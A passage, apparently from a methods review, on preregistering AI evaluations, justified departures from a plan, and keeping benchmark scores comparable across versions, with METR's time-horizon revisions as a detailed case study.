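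The method has demanding assumptions. The agent has to report accurately what it did, and its choices on small subsamples have to resemble its choices on the full data. It also has to choose the same analysis often enough to be counted across replays, which is unlikely with a prompt like "find me something interesting". Most importantly, the prompt must not depend on the data. If a researcher reads the agent's first result, dislikes it and rewrites the prompt, replaying the agent will correct for the agent's choices but not the researcher's.

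## Committing to a measure in advance and departing from the plan

Researchers' choices are hard to correct for after the fact, so reformers in medicine and psychology ask researchers to make them first. A preregistration records a study's hypotheses, measures and analyses in advance, so that readers can compare the plan with the published result. But most plans need changes later, and methodologists disagree about how much a plan is worth once researchers have departed from it.

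### What a plan has to fix

AsPredicted, a website where researchers register studies, asks for the hypothesis, the measure, the rules for excluding observations and whatever will determine the sample size. In 2021, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, in *Preregistering NLP Research*, used its form as a starting point for natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. For an AI evaluation, the plan should be specific enough that two people who followed it would calculate the same score from the same outputs. For the test of 500 science questions, that might mean the following:

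| Part of the plan | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A science benchmark | The 500 questions in a named file |
| Scoring | Correct answers | A named script extracts the final answer and compares it with the key |
| Exclusions | Faulty questions | Drop a question only if two experts who haven't seen the scores agree that it has no correct answer |
| Denominator | Valid runs | Every question that the exclusion rule leaves in |
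| Failed runs | No rule | Retry connection errors twice, and count time-outs as wrong |
| Threshold | Strong performance | Extra safeguards apply at 75% or above |
| Stopping rule | Enough runs to be confident | One run per question, with no additions |

The rule on time-outs would have settled in advance whether the model scored 76% or 80%.

Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents adds several items. Researchers give the exact model version and the date they used it, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. They include every prompt word for word and, if a language model does the grading, its version and prompt. They also disclose their pilot tests. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is not wrong in itself, but readers should know about it, because the chosen prompt may be the one that gave the expected result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a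 format for reporting evaluations that covers whether the developers of a test registered their design, including how they would select and exclude tasks, before they built it.

Some recent AI studies carefully document the timing of their plans. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) gives a hash of its plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. It also discloses that in one set of training runs, three came before the plan and ten after. By comparison, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, describes its registration as time-stamped before the manuscript went online, which doesn't by itself show that the plan came before the analysis.

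The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of language models, kept the test data sealed until the researchers froze the plan. It also required a new label for the results after any repair that changed the requests, the scoring or how the software read the answers. Each such repair in effect started a new evaluation version, so nobody could mix old and new scores by accident.

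In a *registered report*, peer reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. If they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan or identify their changes. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that this protects negative results and lets reviewers catch design flaws before the experiment is run. With an ordinary preregistration, outsiders may not read a flawed scoring rule until the study is over.

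### What the commitment achieves

The best-developed argument for preregistration relies on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's concept of *severity*. A claim passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed, or done less well, had it been false. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one. A developer who names one comparison in advance and tests it at the 5% level has a 95% chance of finding no improvement. If the developer can pick the best of five independent comparisons, that chance falls to 77%, so a positive result is much weaker evidence that the new model is better. Mayo attributes failed replications mainly to this kind of selection in her blog post *Promises and Pitfalls of Preregistration* (2024).

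Severity depends on the test, the result and the exact claim, and the assumptions behind the statistics must also hold approximately. It is not the probability that the claim is true. Registering a test does not make it more severe. A researcher who privately ran one sensible analysis has done just as severe a test as one who registered it, but only the second can show others that the test was severe.

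A commitment also can't make a bad measure valid. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a test of whether GPT-4 could track a character's false belief about an object. The model scored 97.5% when the object was in a box and 0% when it was on a box. A researcher could have registered the first version, followed the plan exactly and concluded that GPT-4 understands beliefs. Lin therefore wants researchers to validate a measure before they build an experiment on it.

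Preregistration also offers limited protection against dishonesty. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that someone could run the study first and register it afterwards, or register several plans and mention only the one that worked.

### Good reasons to change a plan

Researchers often learn something that makes the original plan look wrong. Lakens (2024) argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* that deviating can lower or raise the severity of a test, and can also make the conclusion more valid. He distinguishes five situations in which researchers might deviate, all of which can arise in AI evaluation.

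One reason to depart from the plan is an unforeseen event. Suppose a provider withdraws a model after it has answered 400 of the 500 questions. If the questions ran in random order, the score on those 400 is still unbiased, and its standard error rises only from about 1.9 points to 2.1. The evaluator didn't choose where to stop, so the test is nearly as severe as planned. But if the hardest questions came last, the score will be too high.

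The plan may contain an error. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (Fischetti, 2026), a study of how to train neural networks, had a registered rule that excluded any case whose best learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step, was at the edge of the range tested. But only two learning rates reached the final stage, so the best was always at an edge, and the rule would have excluded every case. Readers can recognise this mistake without seeing the results. The choice of a replacement rule deserves more scrutiny, because there may be several options and they may favour different results.

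The plan may also be missing information. If an evaluator registered "accuracy" but forgot to say how to score time-outs, the result could be 76% or 80%. The claim that the model scores above 70% holds either way, but the claim that it scores above 78% depends on a rule that the evaluator has to invent after seeing the data, so it hasn't passed a severe test. Reporting both figures makes this dependence clear.

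A plan may also rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. The standard error of 1.9 points is correct only if the questions are independent. Suppose they come in groups of five, with each group about a single passage, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The correct standard error is then √3 times as large, or 3.3 points. Under the original plan, a score of 76% would be significantly above a target of 70%, but with the correct standard error it isn't. Correcting the standard error departs from the plan but makes the test more severe, because a model that is no better than the target is now less likely to pass.

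Lakens's last reason for departing from a plan is the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis, a background claim that the test relies on, such as that the scoring program works. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how AI models represent information, tested its metric code on artificial data with known answers before analysing real data. The code failed two of six checks. One was a near miss, but in the other an estimate was off by up to 0.057 when the permitted error was 0.02. Keeping to a plan with a faulty estimator would protect the researchers from a charge of cherry-picking but still give them a wrong answer.

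Severity and validity can also conflict. Fixing a wrong answer key makes the score a better measure, but if the evaluator looked for errors only because the score was disappointing, the claim that the model did well has passed a less severe test than planned.

### Reporting deviations

Readers can judge a deviation only if they know what changed, why, and how much the researchers knew at the time. A table with one entry per deviation is the easiest way to show this. For the science test, an entry might look like this:

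| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "Count time-outs as wrong" |
| Type of change | Treatment of failed runs |
| Reason | A server fault caused all 25 time-outs |
| Timing | After the evaluator knew the score |
| What the evaluator did | Reran the 25 questions, of which the model got 15 right |
| Effect on the result | 76% as planned, 79% with the reruns |

The timing of a change matters most. Changing a rule carries little risk of bias before data collection and a lot once the results are known, with stages in between, such as when researchers have opened the data but haven't yet run the planned analysis. Researchers should list separately any choices that the plan left open, which aren't deviations but give them the same freedom. Whenever possible, they should also report the result of the originally planned analysis.

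*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, keeps a ledger that marks each of its predictions as passed, failed or unscoreable. The researchers never convert an unscoreable prediction into a pass or a failure. Readers can count the unscoreable predictions, so the researchers can't quietly drop a failed one by declaring the measurement faulty.

Most preregistered studies need such a table. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, collected estimates from several fields:

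| Field | Sample | Share with at least one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 98 studies | 59% |
| Psychology | 27 studies | 93% |
| Neuroscience | 92 articles | 84% |
| Exercise trials in cancer patients | 31 trials | 87% |
| Gambling research | 20 studies | 65%, counting only undisclosed deviations |

Researchers disclose deviations much less often than they should. In the smaller psychology sample, which Claesen and colleagues examined in 2021, 25 studies had deviated, and nine of them disclosed none of their deviations. The percentages in the table show that a reader can't assume a preregistered study followed its plan, but they count trivial changes along with serious ones, so they don't show that most preregistered findings are unreliable.

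### Whether a flexible plan is worth anything

Rubin concludes from these figures that researchers treat a preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", a phrase popular with its advocates. He argues that such a plan doesn't help readers judge severity at all:

1. The severity of a test depends on how often the whole procedure would pass a false claim if researchers repeated it on many new samples.
2. Researchers who allow themselves to adapt will run different tests on different samples. Someone who planned Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups are equally variable, will switch to Welch's t-test when they aren't.
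3. Each additional test gives a false claim another chance to pass, which raises the error rate.
4. Nobody can foresee every problem that a new sample might bring, so the number of tests is unknown, and so is the error rate.
5. Without a preregistration the error rate is also unknown, so a flexible preregistration leaves readers no better off.

The conclusion applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researchers would have departed from it had the data looked different. Rubin extends the forking-paths argument to changes that researchers make for good reasons.

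One possible reply is to calculate the error rate only for the test the researchers actually ran. Rubin answers that new samples would raise unexpected problems for this test too. If the researchers refuse to adapt it, it will sometimes be invalid, and if they adapt it, the number of tests is unknown again.

The third premise is the weak one. Rubin uses the formula 1 − (1 − α)^k, which is the chance that at least one of k independent tests gives a false success. But a researcher who switches to Welch's test still runs only one test on each sample. Suppose she uses Student's test on 80% of samples and Welch's on 20%, and each gives a false success on 5% of the samples where she uses it. The overall error rate is then 5%, and it would be the same with fifty tests to choose from. It rises only if she tends to choose a test when it will give a favourable result, a tendency that Gunsilius and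 colleagues measure with λ.

Rubin could reply that readers often can't tell whether the choice was innocent. If the replacement test both fits the data better and gives a more significant result, they would have to know what the researcher was thinking to tell why she chose it. A preregistration reduces this difficulty by showing which test she originally intended. Readers can then ask for that test's result too, and if both tests support the claim, her motives hardly matter. Lakens, as Rubin describes him, takes this approach by asking peers to consider which other analyses would have been defensible and what results they would have given.

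Rubin objects that this covers only the current sample, and that other samples might have called for other tests. Lakens wants readers to judge a particular deviation using everything they know about it, while Rubin wants them to evaluate the procedure's error rate across all the samples it might have been applied to. A flexible plan can't provide an exact error rate, but it can still give readers good evidence about whether a deviation made success easier.

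Rubin accepts that preregistration helps when researchers treat the procedure as fixed. He thinks this is realistic in industrial quality control, where people understand their tests well, but rarely in science. Many AI benchmarks are closer to quality control, because a script can run the questions, score the answers and apply the threshold without further human decisions.

### Popper's severity and Mayo's

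Rubin makes a separate point about Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by trying to refute theories. Lakens and his colleagues have justified preregistration by appealing to Popper. But Popper measured severity differently, as

p(e | h and b) ÷ p(e | b),

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. If a hypothesis gives a result a 90% probability and background knowledge alone gives it 10%, the severity is 9. It is 9 whether the researcher wrote down the hypothesis last year or invented it this morning, so a preregistration adds nothing to the calculation. Popper also required tests to be "sincere", but by this he meant that the result should be unlikely on existing knowledge and that a serious rival theory should predict something else. Other scientists can judge both without knowing how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis.

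Rubin seems right about Popper. Mayo herself once wrote that her approach "does not find its home in a Popperian framework". But this doesn't make Popper's measure better for evaluators. His measure treats a developer's only comparison the same as the best of five if the reported results are the same. Popper relied on other scientists to expose weak claims through criticism and further tests, and they can do this better if they know about the other four comparisons.

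In August 2026 Mayo agreed with Lakens on the purpose of preregistration, in a post titled *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*. The social rationale is that preregistration lets peers check whether a researcher's decisions made a test less severe. The logical rationale is that selection changes the error probabilities and therefore the strength of the evidence. Some claims that researchers form from the data still pass severe tests, so Mayo doesn't conclude that every hypothesis must come before the data.

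Mayo disagrees with many Bayesians about the logical part. Suppose an evaluator keeps adding runs until the new model looks better. On a common Bayesian view, the final data mean the same as if the evaluator had planned that number of runs from the start. Mayo rejects this because adding runs this way is much more likely than running a fixed number to favour a model that is no better. Someone who holds the Bayesian view can still want a stopping rule when planning a study, but has a less clear reason to trust a finished study less because it lacked one.

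In the post, Mayo doesn't address Rubin's argument about deviations. Mayo, Rubin and Lakens all accept that hidden selection raises the error rate in Mayo's sense, and that a detailed plan that researchers strictly follow helps expose such selection. Rubin disagrees with Mayo about whether unreported tests should count against a claim that doesn't depend on them, and with Lakens about whether an openly reported deviation leaves readers with anything useful to assess.

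### Planning exploratory work

When van Miltenburg and colleagues made their proposal in 2021, they found only four papers in the main archive of NLP research that mentioned preregistration. One objection to preregistration is that much of this work is exploratory engineering, in which researchers build something, see what it does and decide what to try next. Gelman and Loken similarly say they could never have formulated the most important hypotheses in their own applied research ahead of time.

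*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic cites a 2019 study of a multilingual language model, which found that what the model learned in one language carried over best to languages with similar structures. The sceptic doubts that the researchers could have foreseen this, or even known which kind of similarity to examine. The other philosopher replies that the researchers could have listed the possibilities in advance or called the work exploratory.

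The sceptic also shows how a rigid rule could backfire. Ann and Bob both expect one method to beat its rivals, but each finds that a rival wins. Ann reports the rival's success as though she had predicted it. Bob keeps looking for new datasets until his favourite wins. Both papers mislead readers, Ann's about what she had predicted and Bob's about which method works. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to relabel a study as exploratory, so that Ann can report her finding honestly and has less reason to behave like Bob.

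Researchers can address much of the objection by planning in stages. They can explore freely, register a claim, and then test it on data they haven't used. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest collecting a new test set for this, or registering only the human evaluation of a system's output. A reviewer of the dialogue proposed intermediate reports, in which researchers publish the result of each registered step before registering the next, so they can't drop an unwelcome result from the final paper.

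Vaccaro's template also lets researchers register decision rules. For example, they might plan to give the model 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. Registering such rules also answers Rubin's objection for any problem the researchers foresee. With two possible tests, each at the 5% level, the overall error rate can't exceed 10%, however they choose between them.

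None of this helps with a problem that nobody expected. Most NLP studies also reuse existing datasets, so researchers can notice a pattern in the data and then register it as a prediction. If registration had to come before data collection, the sceptic says, each dataset could support only one preregistered study. The other philosopher welcomes the pressure to create new test sets, but creating them could be expensive for a small research group.

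### Registering before the model exists

This problem is worse with language models. In psychology, a preregistration is credible largely because the data don't exist yet, but a researcher can generate data from a public language model at any time. They can try a hundred prompts in an afternoon, register the one that worked, and repeat the test the next day as the registered study.

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with a list of eligible future models, and then run the study on the first eligible model to come out. The list has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies, or researchers could skip a model whose results they didn't like. They also have to specify what counts as an invalid output and how many would disqualify a model.

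Thomas and colleagues counted how many false results disappeared from one model to the next, and they also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok.

That evidence is weaker than it seems, because six of the seven configurations came from the food-diary task, where coin tosses would have repeated about two of the false results and Grok repeated one. Only one came from the more informative task of spotting AI-written reviews. The idea doesn't depend on these figures, though, because a researcher can't tune a prompt to a model that nobody has built, and can only hope that the prompt's quirks carry over.

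Waiting for a newer model without committing would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to search configurations could have found one. Committing has little downside. Someone who registered on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. In simulations with real effects in the diary data, the next model also detected those effects about as often as a second run on the same model did.

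The protocol suits researchers who use a language model as an instrument and don't much mind which one. It doesn't help evaluators who need to know whether a particular public model is safe. They have to rely on new or sealed questions instead.

### A study that failed its own test

A study can name its model and still get unstable measurements from it, as Zhu and Zhang (2026) found in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. Thomas and colleagues assume that the measurements will be reasonably stable once the model is named. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model could judge from part of a solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. Before testing this, they registered minimum standards for the consistency of the model's judgements and ruled out changing those standards later.

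The model failed the consistency check twice. In the first round, the researchers asked it to repeat its rankings within the same session and required a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order, but the result was 0.40. In the second, they used a different method, sent identical requests the next day and required agreement of 0.99, but the result was 0.78. Every request had arrived and every answer was in the right format, so ordinary engineering checks would have found nothing wrong.

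Zhu and Zhang could have lowered the requirement to 0.40 and carried on, and without the registration nobody would have known. Instead they stopped, and never tested their original hypothesis. Follow-up experiments suggested that the delay wasn't the cause, because agreement was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days. Changing providers didn't fix the problem either. One cause was that the model rated many of the solutions almost equally, so tiny fluctuations changed their order. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task was close to a worst case, so the result doesn't show that language models are poor judges in general.

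The plan worked as intended, but it was flawed because Zhu and Zhang had set its thresholds without first measuring how much the model's answers varied. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand requests, compared with the nearly 53,000 they made, would have shown that neither threshold could be met. An evaluator should therefore measure the noise before committing to a threshold. Otherwise, if the threshold can't be met, the only choices are to abandon the study, as Zhu and Zhang did, or to lower the standard after seeing the result.

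### Checking papers against plans

A preregistration can expose a changed measure only if somebody reads it. In a survey of reviewers for medical journals, 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and attributes it to the amount of work involved. That explanation is consistent with the one to seven hours per trial that COMPare's researchers needed.

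RegCheck is a free tool from Cummins and colleagues for speeding up the comparison of a registration with the paper. The user uploads both documents and chooses what to compare, such as the primary outcome or the exclusion rule. The software finds the relevant passages in each, and a language model judges whether they match. The user sees each verdict beside the original passages and can overrule it. Cummins and colleagues prefer this to asking a chatbot to compare the two files, because a chatbot's answer can vary with the phrasing of the request, and a mistake about one feature can affect its verdict on the next.

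RegCheck's accuracy is still under evaluation. Even a perfect version would compare only what researchers wrote, so it would miss a deviation that the paper conceals. It would also work poorly on vague registrations, which are common.

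## Keeping results comparable from one version to the next

A registered plan covers a single study, but evaluators use the same AI test for years and revise it along the way. If last year's model scored 60% on version 1 of a test and this year's model scores 70% on version 2, the ten points could come from the better model, the different test, or both. The evaluator can find out by running both models on the same version, either by re-running the older model on the new version (*backfilling*) or by keeping the old version and running the new model on it (*freezing*).

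### Version numbers

People will think of doing either only if they notice that the version has changed. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore gives every test a version such as 3-A. According to its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a revision that could affect scores, such as a new prompt, scoring rule, dataset or time limit, raises the number. A revision that affects only how users run the test, such as renaming an option, changes the letter. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be.

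The guide's example is MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions. Its maintainers revised it twice in February 2026. Version 3-A skipped a competition about whales that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each problem to six minutes. A model with more time may do better, so the number went up. The guide gives illustrative scores, with standard errors of 4 to 7 points:

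| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| Version 4 | 92.0% | 95.5% |

Comparing GPT-4o's old score with GPT-5's new one gives a gain of 4.6 points. Backfilling GPT-4o, so that both models get six minutes per problem, reduces the gain to 3.5 points. Freezing the test at version 3, which allows less time, reduces it to 3.1. These two gains differ because the longer limit helps GPT-5 slightly more than GPT-4o in this example. The standard errors are so large, though, that all of these gains could be noise.

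Backfilling is usually better when the new version corrects errors, because the corrections then apply to every model. But it can be a lot of work, since the evaluator has to re-run every older model in the comparison. Freezing keeps the old scores usable, but it also preserves the old faults, and the old version stops distinguishing between new models once they all get nearly full marks. Freezing can also fail because a competition is no longer available, in which case nobody can run the version that included it.

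Readers can tell from a new version number that scores may have changed, but not by how much. The number also reflects only the maintainers' own changes, so it won't show that a company has updated a model without renaming it.

### Linking through shared items

If a company has withdrawn an old model, nobody can run it on the new version of the evaluation to get a score. An evaluator who kept the model's answers can still link the two versions through the questions that appear in both. Exam boards use the same idea to compare pupils who sat different papers.

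Suppose half the questions in version 2 come from version 1 and the other half are new. The withdrawn model got 50% of the shared questions right. A current model gets 80% of the shared questions and 60% of the new ones right. The safest comparison is 50% against 80% on the shared questions, because it needs no further assumptions.

Estimating the old model's score on all of version 2 does need one. The evaluator can assume that the new questions are harder than the shared ones by the same amount for every model, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For the current model, the difference is

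ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98.

The old model's log-odds on the shared questions are 0, so they should be about −0.98 on the new questions, which corresponds to 27% correct. Its estimated score on version 2 is therefore about 39%, compared with 70% for the current model.

This is a crude form of *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that assign a difficulty to each question and an ability to each test taker. The assumption can easily fail. If the current model saw the shared questions during training, the new ones will seem harder than they are, the estimate for the old model will be too low, and progress will look faster than it was. If several models have been tested on both versions, an evaluator can at least check whether the difference in difficulty is similar for all of them.

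### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has revised a widely followed measure of AI progress, the *50% time horizon*, and published enough detail to show how well these remedies work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than the expert.

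The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or estimates the time if it has no reliable measurement. It then runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. A post that METR published in March 2026 gives the formula for the probability of success:

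p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes in this case.

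The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR includes.

### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026, METR announced Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the tasks and the software that runs them.

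| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with a measured human time | 6 | 5 |
| Models with an estimate | 33 | 14 |
| Software | Vivaria | Inspect |

METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. Another 102 tasks, or 45% of the new suite, were unchanged. Most of the removals and updates were corrections for confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that models could easily cheat on. The added tasks came from HCAST, a larger collection that METR had already drawn on, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper.

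METR backfilled only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available to the public. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others were so far behind the best models when released that they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR ran two models on the new tasks in the old software before their developer retired them, after which this comparison would have been impossible.

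Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but some moved a long way:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

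The older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR summarises the trend by its doubling time, the number of days in which the best models' horizon doubles:

| Period | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for three models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

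METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, but that means 26% more doublings per year. Although none of the models had changed, the horizon grew almost sevenfold each year according to version 1.1, compared with 4.6-fold according to version 1.0.

The long-run figure of 196 days is less reassuring than it looks, because METR calculated it by joining the new estimates to its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those three points cover the first years of the trend and are identical in both calculations, so some of the agreement comes from reusing them. METR could instead have tried to link the two versions through their shared tasks, though most of these would have been too hard for GPT-2 to provide much information.

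The two figures for the trend since 2023 also don't cover exactly the same models, because METR backfilled only some of them. Comparing two models that have both estimates avoids this problem. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold in version 1.0 and 91-fold in version 1.1, or 5.7 doublings against 6.5. That is about 13% more doublings, half the increase that the fitted trends suggest. This is only a rough check, because it ignores every model in between, including GPT-5. METR could have settled the matter by refitting the old trend to only the backfilled models.

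METR notes that the new doubling time of 131 days is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but recognises that this is weak reassurance. The interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than the interval suggests.

The drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days is a difference between two versions of the test, so it isn't further evidence that AI progress sped up. Readers still took the revision as news about AI. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part of the update. AI progress probably did accelerate. Even in version 1.0, the doubling time was much shorter from 2024 than over the whole period, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up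 in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

### Separating the new tasks from the new software

Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, a change in a model's horizon could come from either. To separate them, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs, and three of those models on the new tasks in both programs. For those three, all four combinations are available (in minutes):

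| | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in the old software. The new software lowered it by 17% on the old tasks, but made almost no difference on the new ones. METR concludes that most of the changes came from the tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software.

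That seems right for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is less clear for GPT-4o. Its horizon fell by about a third when METR changed only the software, and by about the same amount when METR changed only the tasks. The intervals around these estimates are very wide. In a more sensitive test, which compared each model's results task by task on the old suite, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software. METR suspects that its old prompts and tools suited those two models slightly better.

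The other two models' results show how noisy the horizons are. On the old tasks, the new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. Neither model's success rate differed significantly between the old and new software.

These extra runs let METR rule out the software as the main cause of the steeper trend, but they can't show which suite is better. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and calls this "a natural consequence" of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite an improvement that was worth a slight change in the quantity being estimated.

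METR was therefore open about redefining its metric, and the change was reasonable because version 1.0 had too few long tasks to measure the best models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate in version 1.0 and 2.3 times in version 1.1. But without a selection rule, nobody can calculate how much the result might have differed if METR had added a different set of 73 equally good tasks. METR could, for example, have decided in advance how many tasks of each length and type to add, then drawn them at random from those that passed the quality checks.

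METR still shows both versions on its public page, keeps a dated list of updates, and has released data for both. A reader who distrusts the new tasks can check the results from the old ones up to November 2025.

### The modelling correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fitting method included *regularization*, a penalty on large values of β that made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones. Flattening that curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks and makes the horizon too long, while flattening a weak model's curve makes its horizon too short. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

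This was a much simpler change than version 1.1. The tasks, the models' results on them and the meaning of the horizon stayed the same, and only the calculation changed. METR could apply the fix to every model using stored results, without rerunning any of them. The correction also made the newest models look weaker, which makes it hard to see as an attempt to exaggerate AI progress.

In its March post, METR then examines how much the estimates depend on other choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours, and its estimate was the most sensitive to these choices.

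| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different but similar set of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
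| Treating all tasks over eight hours as eight-hour tasks | 10–15% lower for recent models |

With the standard curve, a model can get a longer horizon by doing worse on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

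METR tried several alternatives. One limits the chance of success to 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on easy tasks. Another uses the same slope for every model, and a third uses a Weibull survival curve, which treats a model's failure at a task like a death in a survival study. METR also simulated the effect of errors in the human times by adding more noise to them, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise at all. The first column of figures below is METR's 12-hour estimate and approximate values implied by its published percentages:

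| Curve for Opus 4.6 | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Success limited to 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

The published figure is the highest in the table. The curve with a common slope best predicted results on tasks METR had left out of the fit, and it gives a horizon 30% shorter. METR warns against relying on the noise adjustment, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found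 no sign that the model had memorised them.

With this many defensible options, an evaluator could see the results first and then choose a horizon of 5 hours or 12 hours. METR published the alternatives next to its own choice, which resembles multiverse analysis.

### Which claims survive a revision

A revision can change every horizon without changing the measured rate of progress. METR averages human times with the geometric mean. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the metric's main authors estimated that the arithmetic mean would make the average times about 25% longer. If METR had used it from the start, all the horizons would be longer by roughly the same proportion, and the doubling time would hardly differ. If METR switched methods halfway through, the newer models' horizons would appear about 25% longer without any improvement in the models. The author says consistency mattered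 more than the choice of convention.

Later analyses in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) support this. They accounted for people's failed attempts at tasks and the uncertainty in how long they took. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

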